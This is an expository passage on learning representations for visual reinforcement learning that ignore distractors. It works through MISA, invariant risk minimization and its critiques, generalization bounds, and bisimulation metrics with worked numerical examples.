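
Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested nonlinear MISA in three settings. Cheetah Run is a DeepMind Control task in which a two-legged robot earns reward for running fast. In cartpole swing-up, the agent must swing a pole up and then balance it.

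| Experiment | Input | Training | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model learning, Cheetah Run | Pixels | Two random background colours | Two new colours | Model error |
| Imitation, Cheetah Run | Pixels | Two camera angles | A new angle | Error in predicted actions |
| Reinforcement learning, cartpole swing-up | State variables | Spurious copy scaled by 1 and 2 | Copy scaled by 3 | Return |

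The results are curves averaged over 10 random seeds. In the colour experiment, MISA had the lowest error on the new backgrounds. It did worse with only one training colour, as expected, because a classifier with one possible answer has zero entropy whatever the encoder does. A single model trained on the pooled images of both colours also did worse than MISA. The paper does not explain how it computes the error for a new colour, which has no private encoder.

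The imitation experiment used an expert trained on the robot's true state. The expert's behaviour was recorded from two camera angles, and networks were trained to predict its actions from the images. At a new camera angle, MISA's error grew during training, but much more slowly than that of networks trained on one angle or on both without MISA. A low average error does not ensure a good run, because a small mistake can put the robot in a pose that the expert never visited, where the next prediction may be worse.

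The cartpole experiment uses no images. The agent receives the true state, with a little noise on its last entry (the pole's angular velocity), plus a noiseless copy of that entry multiplied by a factor that depends on the environment. It also receives an environment identifier. The noise encourages the agent to rely on the copy during training. But an agent that learned to use the copy when the factor was 1 will overestimate the pole's angular velocity threefold when the factor is 3. SAC trained on both environments had a large gap between training and test returns, even in a version without the noise, and MISA greatly reduced the gap.

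Using a linear encoder may have helped in this experiment. A nonlinear encoder could use the identifier to divide the copy by its factor, which would give the same clean velocity in both training environments. The classifier could not use this velocity to distinguish the environments, but the encoder might still fail at a factor of 3.

The pixel experiments show better predictions in new scenes, but the only experiment that shows better returns, cartpole, doesn't use pixels. None of the experiments trains an agent from images and then measures its return with a new background.

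### Invariant risk minimization

One baseline in the colour and cartpole experiments is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of that name. They wanted to extend ICP to inputs such as images. IRM looks for a representation on which one predictor $w$ is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e L_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}L_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{for every }e,$$

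where $L_e$ is the average prediction loss in environment $e$. For squared error, the constraint means that a given value of the representation must imply the same expected target in every environment where it occurs.

In the earlier speedometer example, the best weight for predicting speed from the push is 1 in all three environments. The best weight for the reading is 0.67 in the baseline environment, 0.83 with the more varied push and 0.25 with the noisier speedometer. The reading alone fails the constraint because no single weight on it is optimal in all three environments.

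Searching for $\phi$ under this constraint is hard, because every candidate requires solving another optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty in practice:

$$\min_\phi\sum_e\left[L_e(\phi)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}L_e(w\cdot\phi)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

$\phi$ makes the whole prediction and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If multiplying the prediction by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero and the penalty is positive. For squared error, the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(\phi-Y)\phi]$. A prediction of 0.67 times the speedometer reading has a gradient of 0 in the baseline environment, but about -1.3 and 4.4 in the others. Using the push as the prediction gives a gradient of 0 in all three.

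Arjovsky and colleagues tested the IRM penalty on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below five, but they flipped it in 25% of cases. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training on the pooled data gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where the theoretical best for a classifier that ignores colour is 75% in both.

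That test result somewhat overstates how well IRM performs. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's settings were chosen by a random search that selected for performance in the test environment.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers apply IRM to the critic's loss in actor-critic agents. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues used this approach in the cartpole experiment, where the gap remained much larger than with MISA. In the colour experiment, they applied IRM to model learning. Its error started high and fell very slowly, and they found it "very brittle to tune". IRM is probably harder to use with a critic, because the critic's target contains its own value estimates and so changes throughout training, while Arjovsky and colleagues assume a fixed target.

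IRM's theory also raises a problem for MISA. Arjovsky and colleagues warn against forcing a representation to have the same distribution in every environment, because the true causes of the target may be more common in some environments than in others. MISA's classifier pushes the encoder towards such a representation. If walkers fall more often in front of red walls, posture helps the classifier identify the wall, and the encoder can lower its loss by removing information about posture.

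### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM's solutions remain invariant in new environments if all relations are linear and the training environments are sufficiently different. With $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$ (the number of independent directions it keeps), they require about $d-r+d/r$ training environments. For 50 input dimensions and a representation of rank 5, that is 55 environments. They tried but failed to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

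*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how badly IRM can do with fewer environments. In its model, a label of 1 or -1 comes with two groups of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the $d_e$ environmental features relate to it differently across environments. The learner receives an invertible mixture of both groups, with unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

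If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the number of training environments $E$ exceeds the number of environmental features $d_e$. When $E\le d_e$, IRM's best solution relies on environmental features. A weighted sum of these features satisfies IRM's constraint if the best predictor gives it the same weight in every environment. This imposes one equation per environment on the $d_e$ weights in the sum, so when there are at least as many weights as equations, some combination will generally appear stable by accident. That combination also carries extra information about the label, so adding it to the invariant features lowers the training loss.

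A plain wall colour has three dimensions (red, green and blue), so by this count even the simplest background needs four training environments. A video would need far more, but the MISA experiments use two.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that drops the environmental features if they lie close to values seen in training and keeps them otherwise. Its IRM penalty is almost zero because it drops these features for nearly all the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, the resulting predictor behaves like one from ordinary training on nearly every input. If the link between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Avoiding this requires training environments that nearly cover the range of possible ones, and ordinary training would then do about as well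 as IRM.

Their theorem is about IRM and similar objectives, but the construction poses a problem for MISA too. An encoder could ignore blue and red walls and still respond to green ones. MISA's losses are computed only on images with blue and red walls, so they would be the same for this encoder as for one that ignores all colours. Whether MISA succeeds on a green wall depends on which of the two encoders the network happens to learn.

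### When the penalty accepts a false invariance

More environments do not always help. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The label is 1 or -1. The digit bit differs from the label with probability 0.1, and the colour bit differs from it with probability $\beta$. Training uses $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$, and the test uses $\beta=0.9$. The table gives the squared-error losses with unlimited data, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 0.5. The last row shows the result of enforcing the penalty's condition exactly.

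| Method | Training, $\beta=0.2$ | Training, $\beta=0.25$ | Test, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, penalty condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical form of IRM does worse in the test than ordinary training. To see why, let $p$ be the prediction when both bits are 1 and $q$ the prediction when the digit bit is 1 and the colour bit is -1, with opposite signs for the opposite inputs. Setting the penalty's gradient to zero for every $\beta$ gives two equations. One of them reduces to

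$$(p-q)\,(p+q-1.25)=0.$$

The solutions with $p=q$ ignore colour. But $p\approx0.96$ and $q\approx0.29$ also satisfy both equations, and this predictor uses colour more heavily than the one ordinary training produces. Since it passes the penalty's check for every $\beta$, no additional environment can rule it out. IRM chooses among the accepted predictors by training loss, which is lower here for the predictor that uses colour. The full definition excludes this predictor by checking the expected label separately for each value of the representation, while the penalty checks only one average per environment.

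Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST and found that IRM lost its advantage over ordinary training but did no worse, possibly because the networks did not reach the exact optimum. With small samples, random variation also makes even the right predictor look slightly different between environments, so enforcing IRM's condition exactly can rule out every predictor except one that always outputs zero.

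### Replies to the criticism

Kamath and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly with some parameter (strictly, their probabilities are analytic functions of it), then almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that satisfies IRM's full definition. For the penalty's condition, their proof needs a continuum of training environments.

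They also observe that the nonlinear counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. They cite work by Ahuja, Wang and others arguing that IRM can improve on ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially. This narrows the criticism but offers little reassurance about an agent trained in front of a few fixed backgrounds, since images of a blue wall and images of a red wall do not overlap at all.

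Other work changes the algorithm. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats the environments as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium between them. Its accuracy is similar to or better than the original's and varies much less between runs, but it came before both critiques and does not make up for missing environments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses the nonlinear case that the original theorem leaves open.

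### Bounds on error in a new environment

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues take a different route to a guarantee. Instead of proving that training finds the right representation, they bound the errors of whatever representation it finds. Let $T$ be a learned dynamics model whose expected error is below $\delta$ in every state of the training environment $M$, and let $M'$ be a new environment. If the dynamics change by at most $L$ times the distance between two representations, the expected model error in $M'$ is at most

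$$\delta+2L\,W_1\big(\pi_{\phi(M)},\pi_{\phi(M')}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\phi(M)}$ is the distribution of representations that the agent encounters in $M$, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The proof pairs each representation in the new environment with one from training. Within a pair, the model's prediction and the true outcome can each change by up to $L$ times the distance between the two representations, which gives the factor of 2.

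If $\phi$ ignores the wall and the agent visits the same poses, $W_1$ is zero and only the training error remains in the bound. If the red wall shifts every representation by 0.5 in the same direction and $L=1$, the bound grows by 1. Computing $W_1$ requires images from the new environment, which the agent is assumed never to have seen. Even with those images, estimating the distance in a 50-dimensional space requires many samples. $L$ is also hard to determine for a neural network. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

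A second bound concerns value. For a policy whose value function changes by at most $L$ times the distance between representations,

$$\left|Q^\pi(x,a)-\bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)\right|\le\frac{J_R^\infty+\gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar Q^\pi$ is the value in the learned model, and $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are its largest errors in reward and dynamics over all images and actions. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 already allows a value error of 1, on a scale that ends at 100 if rewards are at most 1.

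Zhang, Lyle and colleagues argue that this bound improves with the total number of samples as well as the number of environments. More samples from blue and red walls reduce the average error on those walls, but the bound depends on the largest error on any image, including one with a green wall.

In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) bound the loss of return with a quantity that is easier to measure, at least in a simulator. They consider an agent that trains on clean images and then meets distractors. Let $\varrho$ be the largest distance between the representations of a clean image and its distracted version. If the dynamics and starting states stay the same, their bound for an episode of $T+1$ steps is

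$$L_r L_\pi\,\varrho\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the reward changes with the action and the action with the representation. A researcher can render the same pose in front of two walls and compare the codes directly. Lyu and colleagues conclude that this distance matters most for the gap, and their tests on a DeepMind Control benchmark with altered colours and backgrounds agree.

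The bound is too optimistic. Its proof compares the agent's actions with and without distractors along the same sequence of states, but in a real episode a different action leads to a different next state. If the reward depends only on the state, $L_r$ is zero and the bound predicts no loss, even if the walker falls over.

Tang and Liu (2024) note that the field has no generally accepted score for invariance itself, and propose one in *CRIC*. It is 1 for ordinary training and 0 for a perfectly invariant representation, but a constant representation also gets 0, so the score is informative only alongside a measure of performance. Computing it also requires reweighting data from one environment to resemble data from another, which is impossible if the two environments' images never overlap.

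### Causal representations for visual control in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still tries to separate task state from appearance, but much of it uses signals other than environment labels to do so. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as separating content, such as joint angles, from style, such as textures and lighting, while keeping action values the same across visual domains. The survey cites 40–70% improvements in real-robot success rates for methods that separate physics from rendering. These results come from other groups working on different tasks, so it is hard to tell from them how much the causal part contributed.

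One line of work uses the agent's actions to find the underlying variables. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects learning varied skills with identifiability, which concerns when data determine those variables up to simple transformations. An agent that can choose its behaviour can produce variation that a fixed dataset may lack. The guarantees still require assumptions about how the data arise, and the skills must be diverse enough to span the space of skill vectors. *From Pixels to Factors* also takes this approach. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses language as a guide.

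*CF-JEPA* (2026) comes closest to MISA's architecture. It divides the latent state of a world model into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and assumes that visual distractors belong to the uncontrollable part. Unlike MISA and several later methods with a divided latent state, it does not reconstruct images. It also needs no reward data. The agent receives an image of the goal and plans towards it in the latent space. Like Liu and colleagues' test for controllable variables, the method would wrongly treat a traffic light as a distractor, because the agent cannot control it.

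*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word "causal" more broadly. It builds on structural causal models and covers problems such as learning from data that another policy collected, combining such data with the agent's own experiments, and imitating an expert without fully knowing the reward. The main difficulty in these problems is often working out what an action would have caused, and an encoder that ignores visual distractors does not solve that.

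## What a bisimulation distance measures

To work out what is irrelevant, causal methods compare environments, while bisimulation methods compare individual images. Two images count as equivalent if the agent can expect the same rewards from both, now and later, whatever actions it takes. Images of the same pose in front of a blue wall and a red wall are equivalent, so an encoder may give both the same vector.

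### Grouping equivalent states

The idea comes from concurrency theory, a branch of computer science, where bisimulation describes when two processes behave identically. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs in 2003. A bisimulation relation divides the states into groups so that any two members $x$ and $y$ of the same group satisfy

$$R(x,a)=R(y,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(G\mid x,a)=P(G\mid y,a)$$

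for every action $a$ and every group $G$, where $P(G\mid x,a)$ is the total probability of landing in $G$. The two states need not lead to the same next state, only to the same group with the same probability.

Several groupings can satisfy this definition, and giving each state its own group always does. The useful grouping merges as many states as possible. To find it, an algorithm starts with all states in one group and separates those with different rewards. It then separates states with different chances of reaching the current groups, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

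A small example has three states, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and a single action. $A$ gives a reward of 1 and the agent stays there. $B$ and $C$ give no reward, and $B$ leads to $A$ while $C$ leads to $B$. Each state can appear in front of a red or a blue wall, which makes six images. The algorithm first separates the two images of $A$ from the other four because their rewards differ. It then separates the images of $B$ from those of $C$ because $B$ leads to $A$'s group and $C$ does not. It never separates red from blue, so it ends with three groups of two images.

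Tiny differences destroy exact groups. Suppose that the wall never changes colour and that noisy data give a reward estimate at $A$ of 1 in front of the red wall and 1.001 in front of the blue one. The two images of $A$ then belong to different groups. Because the images of $B$ now lead to different groups, they separate too, and then so do the images of $C$, which leaves no images merged.

### From groups to distances

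In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and otherwise varies smoothly with the rewards and probabilities. It is strictly a pseudometric, because different states can be at distance zero. The distance has to compare the states' rewards, which takes only a subtraction, and their probability distributions over next states.

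For the second comparison they use the Wasserstein distance, which appeared earlier in the bound on model error. In a follow-up, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), they explain it with a pile of sand shaped like one distribution and a hole of the same volume shaped like the other. The effort of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to fill the hole.

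For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are 1 apart. One state leads to $A$ with probability 0.6 and to $B$ with probability 0.4, while another leads to each with probability 0.5. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving at least 0.1 of the probability from $A$ to $B$, so the two distributions are 0.1 apart. If the first state always leads to red images and the second to blue ones, all the probability must also move from red images to blue ones, but this adds nothing to the distance as long as the red and blue images of the same state are at distance zero.

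Total variation, a simpler way to compare distributions, treats any two different outcomes as equally far apart. Ferns and colleagues tried a distance based on it in a grid world with 25 cells, and it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But at a discount factor of 0.9, the number of merged states jumped from none to all as they raised the tolerance for merging.

With the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the bisimulation metric is the solution of

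$$d(x,y)=\max_a\Big[\,|R(x,a)-R(y,a)|+\gamma\,W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot\mid x,a),P(\cdot\mid y,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $W_1(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance that uses $d$ itself to measure how far probability is moved. The maximum selects the action for which the two states differ most. Some papers multiply the reward term by $1-c$ and the transition term by $c$. If $c=\gamma$, this changes only the scale of the distance. The unweighted form above also appears in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

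### Solving the three-state example

With a discount of 0.9, the distances in the example follow from three short calculations. From $A$ and $B$ the agent goes to $A$ in both cases, so only the reward differs:

$$d(A,B)=|1-0|+0.9\,d(A,A)=1.$$

$B$ and $C$ have the same reward but lead to $A$ and $B$:

$$d(B,C)=0+0.9\,d(A,B)=0.9.$$

$A$ and $C$ differ in both respects:

$$d(A,C)=1+0.9\,d(A,B)=1.9.$$

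The two images of $A$ give the same reward and both lead to images of $A$. If the distance between them is $\delta$ and the wall keeps its colour, then $\delta=0.9\,\delta$, so $\delta=0$. The images of $B$ lead to images of $A$, and those of $C$ lead to images of $B$, so the two images of $B$ are also at distance zero, as are the two images of $C$. All three distances are still zero if the wall changes colour at random.

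These calculations took the distances in a convenient order. In general, $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it by starting from a guess, such as zero for every pair, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The table shows these iterations for the example, along with the differences in value.

| Pair | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
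| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Red and blue image of one state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each round takes into account rewards one step further ahead. After the first round, the distance between $B$ and $C$ is still zero because both give no reward. It becomes positive in the second round because one of them is closer to the reward.

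Any starting guess leads to the same answer. Suppose two guesses disagree by at most $\delta$ about any pair of states. A transport plan moves a total probability of 1, so its cost differs by at most $\delta$ between the two guesses. The recursion multiplies this cost by $\gamma$ and does not change the reward term, so after one round the guesses disagree by at most $\gamma\delta$, which makes the recursion a contraction. If there were two different solutions, a round would leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. This is the argument of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Ferns and colleagues use to prove uniqueness. Reducing any initial error to 1% of its size takes at most 44 rounds with a discount of 0.9 and 459 with a discount of 0.99.

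### What the distance says about value

The optimal values in the example are $1/(1-0.9)=10$ for $A$, $0.9\times10=9$ for $B$ and $0.9\times9=8.1$ for $C$. Their differences equal the distances. In general the distance is an upper bound:

$$|V^*(x)-V^*(y)|\le d(x,y),$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. The proof computes values and distances side by side, one round at a time. If the bound holds after some round, then moving a grain of probability from $x'$ to $y'$ changes the expected value by no more than the cost of moving it. The expected future values of $x$ and $y$ therefore differ by at most the transport cost. Adding the difference in reward gives the bound for the next round.

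The distance can be much larger than the difference in value, because it adds up differences in reward without cancelling them. Suppose one state leads to a single reward of 1 immediately, and another leads to a single reward of about 1.11 one step later. With a discount of 0.9, both have a value of about 1, but their distance is $1+0.9\times1.11\approx2$. States at distance zero must therefore lead to the same rewards at the same times, which is stricter than having equal values.

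The bound also limits the error in value from merging states that are only approximately equivalent. Ferns and colleagues showed that if every state is within $\varepsilon$ of a central state in its group, the optimal values of a state and its group differ by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this limit is 10, and the maximum possible value is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

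To extend this result to an encoder whose vectors only approximately reproduce the distances, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues add the encoder's largest error over all pairs of states to $\varepsilon$. An encoder that places nearly all images correctly but misplaces one with an unfamiliar red wall still has a large error, so the bound guarantees little about new backgrounds unless someone can rule out such cases.

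### The problem with considering every action

The running time of Ferns and colleagues' algorithm grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. Ten times as many states take over 10,000 times as long, which makes the algorithm too slow for images. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) removes part of this computation for deterministic environments. There, each action has only one possible outcome, so the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states.

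The maximum over actions is still hard to compute. The walker's action consists of six continuous numbers, so trying just five values for each gives 15,625 actions for every pair of images. An agent also can't go back to two stored images and try the same action in both. Its replay buffer contains one action for each image, and two continuous actions almost never match.

The maximum also makes the metric pessimistic. Suppose that in the three-state example $B$ has a second action that stays at $B$ without reward, and both actions at $A$ stay there with a reward of 1. The optimal values are still 10 and 9, because an optimal agent would not stay at $B$. But an agent that always stays collects a reward of 1 per step at $A$ and nothing at $B$. The recursion becomes $d(A,B)=1+0.9\,d(A,B)$, and the distance rises from 1 to 10, the largest these rewards allow.

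In another of Castro's examples, the action labels cause the problem. Action $a$ earns a reward of $K$ in one state and action $b$ earns it in another. With a discount of 0.9, both states have an optimal value of $10K$, but they are also $10K$ apart because the metric compares only actions with the same name. Lax bisimulation, an earlier variant by Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, can match $a$ in one state with $b$ in the other and gives a distance of zero, but it still considers bad actions.

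### The distance for one policy

Castro's alternative, the on-policy bisimulation metric, considers only what one policy $\pi$ does:

$$d^\pi(x,y)=|r^\pi_x-r^\pi_y|+\gamma\,W_1(d^\pi)\big(P^\pi_x,P^\pi_y\big),$$

where $r^\pi_x$ is the expected reward and $P^\pi_x$ the distribution of the next state when $\pi$ chooses the action in $x$. There is no maximum to compute and no need to match actions. If the policy always moves from $B$ to $A$, the distance between them is 1 again. The value bound now applies to the policy's own value function, $|V^\pi(x)-V^\pi(y)|\le d^\pi(x,y)$. Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, trains its encoder on an approximation of this version.

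Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, generalise the bound to distances that discount the future more heavily than the agent does. If the distance uses a factor $c<\gamma$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in value can exceed the distance by up to

$$\frac{2(\gamma-c)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.9$, this allowance is 180, but values can differ by at most 100, so the bound rules nothing out. They still report surprisingly strong results with such short-sighted distances, which suggests that the bounds are a poor guide to what works in practice.

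The on-policy distance has a weakness that the original lacks, as Castro's example with actions $a$ and $b$ shows. Under the optimal policy, both states earn $K$ at every step, so their distance is zero. An encoder that reproduced this distance exactly would give both states the same vector, and the policy could not tell which action to take. A CartPole agent could have the same problem if its policy treats left and right symmetrically. A pole leaning five degrees to the left then has the same future rewards as one leaning five degrees to the right, but the cart has to move in opposite directions. In practice, the critic's loss also trains the encoder and probably keeps the vectors for such states different. But a bound on values does not imply the claim by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues that closer states are more likely to share their optimal actions.

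### When the policy reacts to the background

The on-policy distance can also do the opposite and keep a distractor. Take the version of the example in which the agent can move or stay at $B$, and suppose the wall never changes colour. The policy moves from $B$ to $A$ if the wall is red but stays at $B$ if it is blue. From then on, the agent earns 1 per step in front of the red wall and nothing in front of the blue one. The distance between red $A$ and blue $B$ satisfies

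$$d^\pi(A_{\text{red}},B_{\text{blue}})=1+0.9\,d^\pi(A_{\text{red}},B_{\text{blue}}),$$

so it is 10. The two images of $B$ pay the same reward now and lead to these two images, which gives

$$d^\pi(B_{\text{red}},B_{\text{blue}})=0+0.9\times10=9.$$

The distance is correct for this policy. The red image of $B$ has a value of 9 and the blue one has a value of 0, because the colour affects the agent's choices and therefore its future rewards. But an encoder that learns this distance has to represent the colour, so the policy can keep reacting to it. The original metric is zero here because it compares the two images under the same action, whether moving or staying.

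Luo and colleagues prove under what conditions each version ignores distractors. In an exogenous block MDP, where the noise evolves independently of the task state and the agent's actions, the original metric is zero between any two images with the same task state. Their proof starts with all distances at zero and shows that each round of the recursion keeps the distance between two such images at zero. The two images have equal rewards, and for any action they have the same distribution over next task states. The next images can therefore be paired so that both members of each pair show the same task state. The previous round left these pairs at distance zero, so the transport term is also zero.

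This argument holds however the backgrounds evolve, as long as they do not change the probability of reaching each task state. It also applies to a bystander who steps back as the walker approaches, a case that the exogenous block MDP excludes.

For the on-policy metric, Luo and colleagues also require the policy to be endogenous, meaning that its choice of actions does not depend on the noise. In the example, the policy would have to choose actions in the same way for both images of $B$.

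Training does not guarantee such a policy, even though a good agent has no reason to react to the wall. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that if the policy keeps improving towards an optimal one, the distances converge to those of the optimal policy. But Luo and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can still react to distractors when two actions are equally good. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.11 one step later, which are worth the same at a discount of 0.9. A policy that takes the first in front of a red wall and the second in front of a blue one is optimal, but the distance between the two images is 2, by the same calculation as before.

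Exact ties between actions are probably rare in tasks like walking, but near-ties may be common, and an agent has little incentive to break them the same way on every background. SAC rewards randomness, which should help in principle because its ideal policy gives equally good actions equal probability, whatever the background. However, SAC's actor usually produces a single bell-shaped distribution over actions. If two good actions lie far apart, the distribution may have to centre on one of them, and which one could again depend on the background.

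Luo and colleagues also show that a representation can preserve rewards and transitions without preserving the action values $Q^\pi$ of a policy that reacts to noise. This corrects a classic result on state abstraction, which held that such a representation preserves the action values of every policy. In the example, moving from $C$ to $B$ is worth 8.1 in front of the red wall but nothing in front of the blue one, where the agent then gets stuck at $B$. A critic that receives the same vector for both images cannot get both values right. An encoder that already ignores the wall avoids the problem, because any policy that uses only its vectors must ignore the wall too. The difficulty is in learning such an encoder while the policy still reacts to the wall.

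### Distances that do not depend on the policy

Liao, Zhang and Yu (2023), in *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to bring back the maximum over actions in a form that a neural network can learn. They object to policy-dependent distances for two reasons. Early in training, a policy may earn no reward anywhere, which makes every distance zero. Under a poor policy, two states can also be far apart even though their optimal values are nearly equal.

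Their distance compares pairs of a state and an action:

$$D(x,a;\,y,b)=|R(x,a)-R(y,b)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}D(x',a';\,y',a')\Big],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are independent draws of the next states. The distance between two states is the maximum of $D(x,a;\,y,a)$ over $a$. This has the same form as the equation for optimal action values, in an imaginary task where one player controls two copies of the environment and earns the difference between their rewards. Liao and colleagues can therefore use standard reinforcement learning to estimate it. They train a second actor to find the action that best tells two states apart, which replaces the search over all actions.

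If transitions are deterministic, the resulting distance between states is the same as the original bisimulation metric, including its pessimism. If transitions are random, the independent draws can give a state a nonzero distance from itself. For example, if a state leads to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability, and $A$ and $B$ are 1 apart, two independent draws differ half the time, so with a discount of 0.9 the state is at a distance of 0.45 from itself. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by pairing each outcome with an identical one.

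Liao and colleagues tested the method on eight DeepMind Control tasks, training for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds per task. Overall, it did better than standard SAC and three methods based on policy-dependent distances, both on plain backgrounds and with driving videos behind the robot, but its lead was clearer on plain backgrounds. Since a robust distance should help most when there is something to ignore, the gain may come more from learning action values efficiently than from discarding distractors. Policy independence was also not enough by itself, since the method performed poorly when they trained the encoder only through the distance between states, without comparing state-action pairs.

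### Bisimulation groups and the causal ancestors of reward

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues claim that the groups of a bisimulation correspond to the causal ancestors of reward. They conclude that the representation contains information about all the ancestors and nothing else. If this were right, the metric would achieve the aim of the causal methods without ready-made variables or environment labels, both of which ICP requires.

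The second half of the claim holds for the original metric under the assumptions of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues' theorem on causal ancestors. The theorem states that two states are bisimilar if they agree on all the causal ancestors, however much they differ elsewhere.

The first half would require every change in an ancestor to move the state to a different group. The proof starts with a weaker claim, that the distance "can be > 0" when an ancestor changes. It then covers only changes that alter the present or future reward, and concludes that the representation encodes every ancestor. But some changes in an ancestor have no effect on the reward.

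A state's bisimulation group depends only on the causal ancestors of the reward, but it does not always determine their values. For example, if an agent earns a reward for pressing a button while a freely swinging lamp is far from the centre on either side, the lamp's position is a direct cause of the reward. But replacing the lamp's position and velocity with their mirror images does not change the rewards that any sequence of actions earns, so bisimulation merges the two states. The same can happen with several variables. If the reward is the product of two constants that can each be 1 or -1, both are causes, but bisimulation records only whether they are equal.

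The original bisimulation metric can keep symmetric states separate. For example, two mirror-image CartPole states are a nonzero distance apart, because pushing the cart left helps in one and hurts in the other.

Merging the lamp's two sides is harmless for the original task and makes the representation smaller, but it becomes a problem when the task changes. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues argue that a bisimulation representation will also serve any new reward function whose causal ancestors are among the old ones. But if the agent now earns its reward only when the lamp is on the left, the ancestors are the same, and the representation no longer contains which side the lamp is on. In their experiment, an encoder trained on walking did support standing and running. All three tasks reward similar aspects of the same body's posture and motion, so this was a fairly weak test.

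The proof also uses the original metric, while the algorithm approximates the on-policy metric, for which both halves of the claim can fail. Wall colour is not an ancestor of reward in the simulator, but it made the distance between the two images of $B$ equal to 9. The direction a pole leans is an ancestor of reward, but the distance between the two directions is zero under a symmetric policy.

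## Training an image encoder to match bisimulation distances

An agent that learns from images cannot compute the bisimulation distance between every pair of states, so it has to estimate distances while it learns to act. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, does this by training the encoder $\phi$ so that the distance between the vectors of two images approximates the on-policy bisimulation distance between them.

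### The prediction losses of DeepMDP

DBC had a close predecessor. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained an encoder together with a reward model $\bar R$ and a transition model $\bar P$ that both work on its vectors. The two losses are

$$L_R=\left|R(x,a)-\bar R(\phi(x),a)\right|,\qquad L_P=W_1\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid x,a),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(x),a)\big),$$

where $\phi P(\cdot\mid x,a)$ is the distribution of the next image's vector. In their experiments they treat transitions as deterministic, which reduces $L_P$ to the distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. This is a form of self-prediction, meaning that the representation and the action together predict the next representation. No part of the loss involves redrawing the image.

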